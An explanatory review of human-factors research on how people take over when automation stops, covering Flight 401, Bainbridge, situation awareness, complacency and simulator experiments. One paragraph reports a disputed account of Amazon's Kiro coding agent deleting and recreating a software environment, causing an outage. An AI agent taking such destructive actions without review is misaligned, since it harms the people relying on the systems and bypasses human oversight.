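# What people do when an automated partner suddenly stops working

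## What taking over involves, and why it may be hard

People share many tasks with automated systems. An autopilot holds an aircraft at its altitude while the crew talk to air traffic control, a controller keeps a chemical process at its set temperature while an operator watches the displays, and an AI agent writes code that a programmer later reviews. Sometimes the system stops before the task is done, and the person has to do its part by hand, often at short notice and in unusual conditions. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied what happens next for more than four decades. They look at whether people take the task back, how quickly they do so and how well they then perform. Good results on one of these measures don't guarantee good results on another, since a driver can take the wheel within a second and still steer into the barrier.

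Many automated systems rely on a person to keep the task safe or running after the automation stops, so how people respond matters in practice. A rule that an operator must stay ready to take over assumes that the operator will be able to do so.

Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 is a standard example of a takeover that never happened. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the flight in its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973). The Lockheed L-1011 left New York for Miami on the evening of 29 December 1972 with 163 passengers and 13 crew. As the crew prepared to land, the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down and locked did not come on. They broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and headed west over the Everglades, and the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The first officer then took out the light's lens and jammed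 it when he tried to put it back. The captain sent the second officer into a bay below the flight deck to look at the gear through an optical sight, and an airline maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit went down to help.

Meanwhile the aircraft had begun to sink. When it was 250 feet off its altitude, a chime sounded for half a second, but nobody remarked on it or corrected the descent. A controller in Miami saw a reading of 900 feet on his radar and asked how things were coming along, but radar displays often showed stray values and he had no doubt that the aircraft was safe. The crew replied that they would like to turn back. Seconds before the impact, the first officer asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet, and the captain exclaimed, "Hey, what's happening here?" The crash killed 99 people, and two survivors later died of their injuries. About eight minutes passed between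 the crew's first call to the tower about the light and the impact, going by the times in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Lockheed L-1011-385-1 TriStar 1 N310EA, Friday 29 December 1972* and the accident report.

A pilot could turn off the autopilot's altitude hold by accident. According to Code7700's *Case Study Eastern Airlines 401*, published on a website for pilots, a push of 15 pounds on the control wheel was enough to override the selected pitch function, after which the autopilot only stabilised the aircraft's attitude. Some indicator lights went out, but no disconnect warning sounded. An amber light should have kept flashing after the altitude chime, but in Eastern's configuration it did not operate below 2,500 feet. The summary in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Lockheed Model L-1011* describes an inadvertent disconnection of the autopilot, which is a little too broad,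 because part of the autopilot was still working. That can only have made the loss of altitude hold harder to notice.

### Stops, wrong outputs and withdrawals

The altitude hold stopped contributing before the task was over. This differs from a system that keeps running but produces wrong output. The distinction matters when interpreting the evidence because the two events demand different things of a person. Somebody reviewing faulty code has to notice an error in what is there, while somebody taking over after a stop has to supply what is missing.

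Recent reporting on an AI agent describes a different kind of failure from Flight 401's. In February 2026, TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* relayed a *Financial Times* story, based on anonymous sources, that an outage followed after an agent in Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, set out to delete and recreate a software environment. Amazon disputed parts of the story and attributed the outage to misconfigured access controls. If the anonymous account is right, the agent took a harmful action rather than stopping, and the missing safeguard was human review before it acted.

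According to the abstract of an aviation keynote, *Distraction, Inattention and Monitoring*, operators have trouble getting back into the control loop when the automation has become inoperable, cannot deal with the situation or has made an unacceptable response. The trouble may well be common to all three cases, but findings about one do not automatically apply to the others. For example, a radiologist who quickly spots a machine's bad recommendation may be slow to read the scan without a recommendation, and the reverse is also possible.

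A failure is silent when the system does not signal it and the person must detect it from its effects. An announced failure comes with an alarm, a message or a request to take over. The failure on Flight 401 fell between the two. The chime signalled a deviation in altitude but gave no information about the autopilot, so a crew member who heard it would still have had to work out the cause.

Withdrawal is the deliberate removal of automated help by an experimenter, a regulator or the user. The person doing the task usually knows the help is gone, and has no fault to diagnose. Studies of withdrawal therefore provide good evidence about how well people do the task by hand, but very little about whether they would have noticed a failure.

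### The steps of a takeover

To take over, a person must notice that the automation has stopped, work out the state of the task, decide to step in, and then do the work competently. Each step depends on the one before, so moderate weakness at every step adds up. For example, a person who succeeded at each step nine times out of ten would complete all four only about two times in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66).

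People are most likely to miss a failure when the sign of it is faint and they are busy. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, concludes that people most often miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their gaze. A silent stop in a reliable system often has all of these properties. It is even easier to miss when people are occupied with other work, and automation is usually installed to free them for other work. Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt, who studied interruptions in the cockpit, counted preoccupation with one task among the more common forms of crew error. They cited Flight 401 and a DC-9 whose crew, absorbed by an unstable approach, landed with the wheels up.

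Automation can also hide its own approaching failure. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that an automatic controller counteracts changes in the variable it controls. If a tank starts to leak, the controller opens the inlet valve wider to keep the level steady. The display looks normal until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be too large for anyone to control. She concluded that automatic systems that people have to monitor "should fail obviously" and not decline gradually, even though gradual decline is praised in human performance.

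After noticing a problem, the person needs to find out what is going on. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift, to get a feel for what the process was doing. By the time they took over, they had predictions and half-made decisions to draw on, as well as the readings. An operator called to the controls by an alarm has none of this preparation, and must base any fast response on minimal information. When the first officer asked about the 2,000 feet, he had sensed that something was off but did not yet know where the aircraft was.

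A person who understands the situation may still not step in, because the system might recover by itself or somebody else might be dealing with it. Bainbridge drew on earlier experiments to argue that people must know which tasks the computer is handling, and how; otherwise they have the same trouble as a human team with no clear allocation of responsibility. The FAA's summary of Flight 401 lists an improper division of duties on the flight deck as a factor, though the confusion there was among people rather than between people and a computer. Workload also matters, but in an unexpected direction. In a study by Sinaiko that Bainbridge quoted, operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. A weaker sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome, might also hold people back, which is why experimenters have measured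 it.

Finally, the person has to do the work itself. They may be out of practice, and automation rarely stops working when conditions are easy.

Experiments and accidents cover different parts of this sequence. When an experimenter sounds an alarm at the moment of failure and times the response, the result measures how long people take to understand, decide and act. Even a fast average response is therefore little evidence that people would notice a silent stop like the one on Flight 401.

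### Other things a person can do

When an automated system stops, a person can take over, wait for it to come back, switch to another tool, ask another person, or drop the task. They may also not respond because they haven't noticed the stop.

Most of these appeared during a brief outage of Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, in February 2026. Hindustan Times' *Founder says productivity across Silicon Valley dropped 90% during brief outage* collected posts from social media. Yuchen Jin, a startup founder, wrote that he had just realised he had not typed a line of code in two months. One user compared the tool to electricity and said it made sense to stop working when the power is off. Another described staring at a code editor as if it were full of hieroglyphics, and a fourth advised others to set up a backup provider and spend one day a week writing without a model. Newspapers pick such posts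 because they are striking, so they show the range of responses but not how common each one is.

Whether waiting counts as a failure depends on the task. Coding can usually wait a few hours. Bainbridge made a similar distinction. If a process is simple and cheap to shut down, it can be shut down automatically, and the harder problems arise when somebody must keep the process stable, as with an aircraft in flight. She thought a person could not take over when a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning. Such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

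Someone who is waiting for an automated partner to recover looks the same from the outside as someone who hasn't noticed that it stopped. If a log records thirty seconds without a keystroke, the person may have seen the failure and judged it temporary, or may have been reading something else. To tell these cases apart, researchers need eye-tracking, an interview or some other evidence of what the person knew.

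### Why practice disappears when it is most needed

Bainbridge argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable will try to replace them with automation, but will succeed only with the parts of the job that are understood well enough to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. By removing the easy parts of the job, automation can make the remaining parts harder.

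Automation also takes away practice. An experienced operator can move a process from one level to another smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skill decays without use, starting with the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. So after a long period of monitoring, an operator with years of experience may have become something like a beginner again. If the output starts to swing when this operator takes over, they can't tell from the displays whether the fault or their own clumsy corrections are the cause. Something is probably wrong with the process at that point, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

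Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. Operators come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom instruction is a weak substitute. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. People posting about the Claude outage expressed a similar worry, although two months without typing code is short by comparison, and they had presumably learned to program without such a tool.

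Making monitoring the operator's only job does not solve the problem. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance from around 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. Alarms can detect faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring the operator to fill in a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as they are made, because the computer was given the job for deciding faster and taking more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if management installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to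 overrule it.

Operators seem to have felt some of this themselves. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Being skilled gave operators status among their colleagues and confidence that they could take over if they had to. Monitoring was boring and carried heavy responsibility, but gave them no chance to acquire the abilities they needed for it.

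She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training. When a system fails every day, its operators get practice in the course of their work.

The paper is an argument and reports no experiment of its own. Its evidence on skill compares experienced with inexperienced operators. Extending that evidence to experienced operators who have spent years monitoring is a plausible inference that needs testing. Which skills fade, and how fast, are empirical questions for which the paper gives no figures. The reasoning is strongest for continuous processes that cannot pause. Where a person can stop for an hour to think, much of the time pressure goes away, and Bainbridge remarked that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers.

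### Situation awareness and the automation conundrum

Decayed skill does not explain Flight 401 very well. The crew did not know that they had to hold the L-1011 at 2,000 feet, and nothing in the accident report suggests that they had forgotten how. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley has worked mainly on this kind of failure. She describes it using the concept of situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the task, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

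Human-factors researchers describe an operator as out of the loop when the operator has lost track of the task, or lost the skill to do it, because automation was doing it. Skill fades over months or years, but operators can lose track of a task within minutes, even if they are experts who flew by hand that same morning.

Endsley traces the loss to three sources in her lecture slides, *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*. The first is monitoring. People monitor poorly over long periods, and they watch automation less closely when they trust it. The second is a change in feedback. Automation may remove cues that a manual operator had, either deliberately, to keep a display simple, or by accident, as when a pilot no longer feels the forces on the controls. The third is engagement. People who control a process take in information about it more actively than people who watch it,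 so even an attentive monitor may know less than someone doing the job.

She derives from these what she calls the automation conundrum, set out in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. More automation can mean automation of more functions, for longer periods, or over longer sequences of work. It can also mean a higher degree of automation, in which the system does more of the work, from gathering information to carrying out the action. The National Academies committee discussed the conundrum alongside a related laboratory finding that more automation tends to improve routine performance but worsen performance when the automation fails.

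The conundrum concerns what happens once a failure has occurred. Better automation also fails less often, so it can make a system safer even if the operator becomes worse at taking over. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system fails 10 times in 1,000 tasks and its operator rescues 8 of the 10, leaving 2 uncaught failures. An improved version fails once in 1,000 tasks, but the operator, now out of the loop, rescues only one failure in five. That leaves an average of 0.8 uncaught failures per 1,000 tasks, fewer than before. If the improvement had only halved the failures, to 5 in 1,000, with the same drop in the rescue rate, 4 would go uncaught, twice as many as in the original system. Whether better automation makes the system safer therefore depends on how steeply human performance falls as reliability rises, which the conundrum does not specify.

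Applying this reasoning to AI, the committee expected systems that help people understand a situation to harm their awareness least, and systems that carry out an entire function, from gathering data to acting on it, to put people furthest out of the loop. In the studies it reviewed, partial automation improved awareness somewhat compared with full automation, but generally not enough to remove the deficit. The committee also expected that making AI systems more transparent would help little if nobody is looking, because a clear explanation on the screen is useful only once something has drawn the person's attention to it.

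Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2015) objected that saying a person "lost" situation awareness focuses attention on the individual instead of the system as a whole. The explanation can also be circular, as the psychologist John Flach warned in the 1990s. The crew is said to have missed the descent because they had lost situation awareness, and the evidence that they had lost it is that they missed the descent. Circularity is a serious problem in accident reports written with hindsight. It is less of a problem in experiments where researchers measure what people know before the failure or separately from it, because the measurement could show either that people were aware of the situation or that they weren't.

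### When is checking worth the trouble?

Explanations of an operator's failure to check are most circular when they rely on the word "complacency", which investigators often use for an operator who did not check. A usable definition has to include a standard. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its actual failure rate and the consequences of missing a failure would warrant.

Suppose that a check takes 1 unit of effort per task, that a missed failure does harm equal to 500 units, and that a check always catches a failure. If the system fails once in 1,000 tasks, a check prevents 500 × 1/1,000 = 0.5 units of harm on average. That is half the effort it takes, so a sensible person will not bother. If the system fails once in 100 tasks, a check prevents 5 units of harm on average and is well worth doing. In general, checking is worthwhile when the failure rate multiplied by the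 harm from a miss exceeds the effort of a check. With these figures, the failure rate must be higher than one in 500.

A person who stops checking the more reliable system will miss all of its silent failures. Each miss will look like negligence afterwards, but the policy was correct, because over 1,000 tasks constant checking would have taken 1,000 units to prevent an average loss of 500. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made essentially this objection to calling operators complacent in 2000. They wrote, "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when the fault may lie with poor system design. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation safety consultancy, reproduces the passage. According to SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, a fair accusation would have to show that the operator looked at something less often than was optimal. A missed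 signal alone does not show this, and the optimal rate is very hard to define.

The example leaves out several considerations, most of which favour checking. Operators rarely know the true failure rate. A system that fails once in 100 tasks has about a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a fault, so a person can see a long run of successes from a machine that fails five times too often to be left unchecked. The harm from a miss can be far greater than 500, and where lives are at stake, checking is worthwhile even at failure rates too low for anyone to learn from experience. The person who saves effort by not checking may also not be the person harmed by a miss. Checking also maintains the knowledge of the task that a person needs to take over, a benefit the example does not count. However, real checks are imperfect, and one that catches only half of all failures is worth half as much.

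*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to do the calculation properly. It uses a cost function to score how people divide their attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This differs greatly from the result of the simple calculation above and shows how much depends on the choice of cost function. When applied to earlier data, the model assigned a higher cost to the monitoring of people whose automation had constant, high reliability. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that operators become complacent.

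Other researchers keep the concept and try to make it less accusatory. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 paper the Aerossurance article discusses, described an operator who weighs the lower workload of reduced monitoring against the perceived risk of a failure. She proposed talking about how people perceive and tolerate risk. This makes the question answerable, because perceived risk can be compared with real risk. An operator who misjudges the failure rate needs better information, while one who judges it correctly but accepts a risk that falls on others needs rules or incentives.

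Low trust does not guarantee checking either. TechTarget cites a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells tools for checking code, so it has a commercial interest in showing a gap between distrust and checking. A developer may expect errors but also expect automated tests to catch the costly ones, and may reasonably skip the check on a throwaway script. But developers under deadline who know they ought to check and don't would give the same answers.

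Moray is right that a missed failure is not enough to infer complacency, but this does not establish that people check as much as they should. The vigilance findings suggest another explanation that does not depend on the operator's judgement, since someone may decide to watch closely and try to, but be unable to keep it up. To separate these possibilities, one has to know how often the system failed, how serious the consequences of a miss were, what the operator had been told and where the operator was looking. Accident investigators seldom know all four, but an experimenter can set the first three and record the last.

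## Laboratory experiments in which a monitored system fails

In the usual experiment, a volunteer works at a simulated cockpit, control room or radar screen while a computer does part of the task. The computer performs well for a while, then fails at a moment the experimenter has chosen. The experimenter records whether the volunteer handles what the computer should have handled, and how long this takes. Researchers use the term return-to-manual performance for how fast and how well a person does the task by hand after automation fails.

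A detection rate or response time means little without a comparison. Some experimenters compare people who used automation with people who worked by hand throughout, to find out whether the automation impaired performance at all. In an early example described in the review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Wickens and Kessel found that operators removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately. Other experimenters compare people whose automation did more of the work with people whose automation did less. This helps a designer choose between two systems, but it can't show whether either group recovered worse than people who never had automation.

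Participants in these experiments usually know that the automation can fail and that they are supposed to step in when it does. They have no colleague who might already be handling the problem, and no manager who will ask why they overrode an expensive machine. If they do nothing, they most likely didn't notice the failure. The experiments are therefore good at measuring detection, speed and skill, but much less useful for measuring willingness to intervene, because participants have been told to do so.

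### Automation that fails at a steady rate

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation with three jobs to do at once. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges, a job mostly handled by a computer. Now and then a pointer drifted from its normal position. If the computer caught the fault, a red light came on and the pointer returned to normal within four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds, with no warning, to spot the pointer and press the right key.

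Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants the computer caught 14 of them in every block, and for others it caught 9 in every block. For the rest it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. The constant and alternating groups had the same number of faults to catch on average, so any difference between them had to come from whether the computer's reliability varied.

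The experimenters expected people to catch fewer of the computer's misses when its reliability was steady. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. The results fitted this prediction. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but in each of the eleven later blocks the participants with changing reliability caught significantly more misses. After the fourth block they caught more than 80%, while the other group stayed at a low level. The better group did not sacrifice other performance, since its response times, tracking and fuel management were no different.

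The computer's overall reliability made no detectable difference to how well people monitored it. People whose computer missed seven faults in every block did no better than people whose computer missed two, although they had more to gain from checking. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who stop checking are sensibly saving effort, because they would then have checked the less reliable computer more. However, the comparison split an already small group in half, and the stakes were trivial because a fault that nobody caught corrected itself after ten seconds. The experimenters had also told everyone to concentrate on tracking and fuel while supervising the gauges, so some neglect of the gauges was close to following instructions.

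For the final 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the gauge automation. Until then it had missed only some of the faults, but now participants had to catch all 16 in each block themselves. Those whose automation had worked at a constant level of reliability improved, but they still caught fewer faults than the other group. Both groups had caught faults at similarly high rates when they practised by hand, so the gap reflected a lost habit of checking the gauges rather than a lack of skill. The partial improvement suggests that seeing a run of faults restores some of that habit.

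This experiment appears to be one of the two in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, which had 40 participants in total. The disadvantage of steady reliability emerged after about 20 minutes under automation. It disappeared when participants had only the gauges to watch; they then detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. So, at least in half-hour sessions, the problem arose only when people had other tasks to do while monitoring. The National Academies committee cites this work as evidence for what it calls the multitasking effect, the tendency of competing tasks to draw attention away from automation.

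A companion experiment in the 1992 report found no significant difference between people's manual performance before and after a spell of automation. Another 24 young adults did the same three tasks. For ten minutes they did everything by hand, for the next ten a computer took over one of the tasks, and then they did everything by hand again, repeating the cycle four times. Six of them had no automation and served as a comparison. With six people to a group, only a large drop in performance would have shown up. The switch back came on a schedule, so nobody had to notice it, and in this respect the experiment resembles a withdrawal more than a failure. Ten minutes of help does not seem to make people noticeably worse at the work itself. The trouble in the gauge experiment came from having to notice that the automation had failed.

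### The first failure

People tend to handle the first failure of a reliable system worse than later ones because they have no reason to expect it. Human-factors researchers call this the first-failure effect. It complicates the experiments described so far, since even the most reliable version of the gauge automation failed twice in the first ten minutes. By the end of the first session, its users had seen more failures than some pilots see from an autopilot in years. Results averaged over dozens of failures therefore come from people who know the automation fails, and probably overestimate how well people would handle a failure they didn't expect.

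Robert Molloy and Parasuraman dealt with this in 1996 by letting the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Participants doing all three flight tasks were worse at catching that one failure than at catching engine malfunctions without automation. More of them caught it if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who watched only the engine display did equally well early and late, which agrees with the 1993 result.

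Single-failure experiments are rarer than they should be because each participant supplies only one yes-or-no result. If 10 out of 20 people notice the failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 72%, and comparing two conditions is even harder. Making the automation fail twenty times produces far more data from the same people, but operators of reliable equipment seldom face such frequent failures.

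It is uncertain how far the results extend to such equipment. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if the automation had been 99% to 100% reliable. They may well be right, but the best automation in their experiment still missed one fault in eight, too many for an autopilot to be certified. Participants responded similarly whether the automation missed one fault in eight or seven in sixteen, but that doesn't establish how they would respond to a machine that never visibly fails.

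### Deciding without the aid

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris studied navigation decisions, which require more understanding than watching a gauge. Participants made these decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that works out a recommendation from stored rules, until it failed. People who had relied on the system then took longer to decide, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. How much control people had kept while the system was working affected how much awareness they lost.

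Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they processed information less actively when the system did the work. That would explain why people who kept more of the control lost less awareness. The experiment treated awareness and decision time as separate outcomes, so the finding is not circular, but the link between them is still a correlation. Boredom or disengagement could have lowered awareness and also slowed decisions, without one causing the other.

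The drawback the experimenters reported was slower decisions. This delay matters a great deal to a pilot on final approach, but very little to someone planning tomorrow's deliveries, if the decisions are good.

### A conflict that the automation misses

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment in simulated air traffic control, reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They assigned 204 students at the University of Western Australia to two kinds of automation, 102 to each. The students accepted aircraft into a sector of airspace, handed them off as they left, and looked for conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that would pass within five nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other. The sector typically held eight aircraft. To resolve a conflict, a student clicked on both aircraft, and one of them climbed 1,000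 feet.

With the higher degree of automation, the computer resolved conflicts by itself as soon as the student had accepted the second aircraft of the pair. With the lower degree, it only highlighted pairs that were flying at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to work out which would conflict and which would narrowly miss, and then act. In both conditions the computer handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six, two in each half-hour scenario. An indicator on the screen showed whether the automation was active, but it did not change when the automation missed a conflict. The computer carried on with the rest of its work, but the student had to handle the six missed conflicts without its help.

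Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts. At 510 knots, a speed typical of the simulation, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum separation. The effect was moderate, a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). The share of missed conflicts that students eventually resolved did not differ significantly between the groups.

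The faster group also raised more false alarms, intervening when aircraft would only have passed close to each other. They may have been readier to click, in which case part of their speed came from acting on less evidence. Or the highlighting may have caused the false alarms by drawing attention to near misses, while the missed conflicts had no highlighting. The comparison does not separate these explanations. Either way, a designer who chooses the lower degree of automation to speed recovery should also expect some unnecessary interventions.

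The students had no time to lose their skills in this experiment. Before using the automation, they had spent an hour judging 560 pairs of aircraft and half an hour running the simulation by hand. The 12-second delay must therefore have come from attention or understanding. Controllers who had relied on such a system for years might be even slower, or their experience might protect them. We can't tell which from an afternoon's experiment with students.

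Griffiths and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a poor recovery can be predicted. Every three minutes they paused the simulation and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task from 1 to 10. They then checked whether the ratings given before a failure predicted how the students handled it. Differences between people accounted for only about 15% of the variation in response time and 37% of the variation in whether a conflict was resolved. The rest came from the same person performing differently from one failure to the next, so choosing the right operators would solve only a small part of the problem.

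Workload was the strongest predictor of whether students resolved a missed conflict. When a student's workload rose one point above their own average, the odds of resolving one fell by a factor of 1.75. For a student who normally resolves 80% of missed conflicts, this would mean resolving about 70%. A one-point rise in fatigue cut the odds by a factor of 1.40, and students who were more tired than the others also did somewhat worse. None of the ratings predicted how fast students responded when both groups were analysed together.

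When students trusted the automation more than they usually did, their odds of catching its next miss went up by a factor of 1.36, contrary to what the word "complacency" suggests. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust may reflect a better grasp of what the automation would and would not do. It may also have been a sign that the scenario was going well and the student was keeping up. The effect appeared among users of the lower degree of automation, but not among users of the higher degree when the experimenters analysed that group alone.

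These findings should be treated with caution, because none of the same team's 2022 results recurred in 2025, although the simulation and the automation were the same. In 2022, the team tested 102 students with the higher degree of automation and found that rising trust slowed recovery, by almost ten seconds per point among people whose trust was already high. Rising fatigue sped up recovery among people who were not very tired, and workload made no difference. The students in the 2025 experiment reported more fatigue and more workload, which might account for some of the change.

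Chance is another possible explanation. The main analysis of the 2025 data included 24 tests of whether a rating, or a combination of ratings, predicted an outcome. About one would be expected to reach significance by chance, and four did. That is more than chance would usually produce, but one of the four could still be spurious. The harm from high workload is the most believable of the four because it appeared under both degrees of automation. It also contradicts the common theory that people recover badly because automation leaves them with too little to do.

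### Does more automation make recovery worse?

Griffiths and colleagues had based their prediction of slower recovery on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Three of its four authors later summarised and defended it in Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues' *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. As long as the system worked, more automation went with better performance and lower workload. More automation also went with lower situation awareness, and with worse performance when the system failed. The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. It resembles Endsley's automation conundrum, but concerns only how much of the work a system does, not how reliable it is.

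In this research, the degree of automation rises when a system does more within one stage of the work or takes on later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. Medical systems, for example, range from those that flag an abnormal reading, at the low end, through those that make a diagnosis and those that recommend a treatment, to an automatic infusion pump that delivers the drug, at the top.

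Because the experiments used very different tasks and measures, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance. It then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (more automation always ranks worse) to +1 (more automation always ranks better). The average was +0.51 for routine performance, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 for performance after a failure, across the nine experiments that measured it. In five of those nine, more automation was associated with worse recovery.

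The benefit in routine work is much better established than the harm after a failure. A one-sided test for the harm gave p = 0.03, but a two-sided test would have given about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The ranking method also loses information. It counts two conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly, so it treats a small experiment that missed a real difference the same as one where no difference existed. It also gives huge and modest effects the same weight.

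The meta-analysis's more striking result came from experiments that compared systems that inform people with systems that choose for them. The average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The results for individual experiments suggest that the −0.90 comes from only two of them, both by the same group in Berlin. Griffiths and colleagues also compared one system of each kind, with 204 participants, and found a moderate loss of speed and no significant loss of accuracy. The meta-analysis seems a fair guide to the direction of the effect, but its estimate of the size is doubtful.

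Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts in realistic simulations. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, consider this a serious weakness. In a 2018 exchange with another researcher, they wrote that human factors models had been of little use for predicting performance over twenty years of realistic simulator studies. The slides for their talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) list simulator studies, many of them on automation, going back to 1997.

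Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed realistic procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system, manually in one condition and with a computer doing progressively more of the work in three others. During the procedure a valve failed. More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with the fault or reduce their workload, and their situation awareness rose where the lumberjack model predicted it would fall. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

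In their reply, Wickens and colleagues objected mainly that the failure was in a valve, which was part of the plant, and not in the computerised procedure system, whose degree of automation the experimenters had varied. A working aid for managing faults might well improve how people handle one. They argued that a test of the lumberjack effect would have required the procedure system to disappear or give wrong instructions.

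They also disputed the rise in situation awareness. The experimenters had asked operators how important various plant parameters were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is currently open, and someone taking over needs the second kind of knowledge. The answers may also have reflected what the operators had learned about the plant in training. This objection is strong, and it means the study provides little evidence about the kind of awareness a takeover requires.

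The lack of an effect on performance is also weak evidence, because only eight crews took part. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.1 standard deviations. The effect on speed that Griffiths and colleagues found was less than half that size. The comparison is rough, because their effect came from separate groups and the 1.1 figure assumes repeated measurements of the same crews, but the study could easily have missed an effect of ordinary size. Every scenario also included a valve fault, so the crews are unlikely to have been surprised by it after the first. When asked directly, the operators gave ratings that pointed towards more out-of-the-loop trouble with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings little weight because performance had not suffered, but the study was too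 small to establish that.

Wickens and colleagues concluded that whether the effect holds in real control rooms is an open question. Their reply did not resolve the criticism that prompted the study, that the model rests mostly on students doing simple tasks. Balfe and colleagues' *Impact of Automation* provides a little evidence against that criticism. It confirmed some of the laboratory results using expert participants and a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation.

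Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had never made clear which failures are a suitable test, and that definitions can be too narrow as well as too broad. They described three aviation safety events that a narrow definition handles badly and proposed a list of the ways automation can fail. Their point is sensible for control room design, because operators have to cope whether a valve or the computer breaks, and a model that applies only to the computer covers a fraction of the failures they face.

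However, the narrow definition is the relevant one for the question of what happens when an automated partner stops. Unlike the Australian students, the nuclear crews were experts and kept their automation throughout, and either difference could explain why more automation did them no visible harm. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment in which licensed crews lose the procedure system itself, without warning and for the first time, halfway through a procedure.

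## Experiments in which the partner is an agent or robot teammate

In the supervisory experiments, volunteers mostly watched a computer do its part of the work and stepped in when it missed something. In other experiments, the person and the machine worked on the same thing at the same time, such as steering one crosshair or carrying one box. This could make a takeover easier, because people who already have their hands on the controls have less catching up to do than people who have been looking at another screen. But it could also make a takeover harder, because people with a capable partner may feel less responsible for the result and hold back where they would have acted alone.

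### An agent that stops aiming

In *Impact of agents' errors on performance, reliance and trust in human-agent collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2020), 24 people played a video game in which they shot down incoming missiles with the help of a software agent. The agent aimed the crosshair, and the player could take over the aiming at any time. *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, 2021, doctoral thesis, University of Strathclyde) describes the same experiment in more detail.

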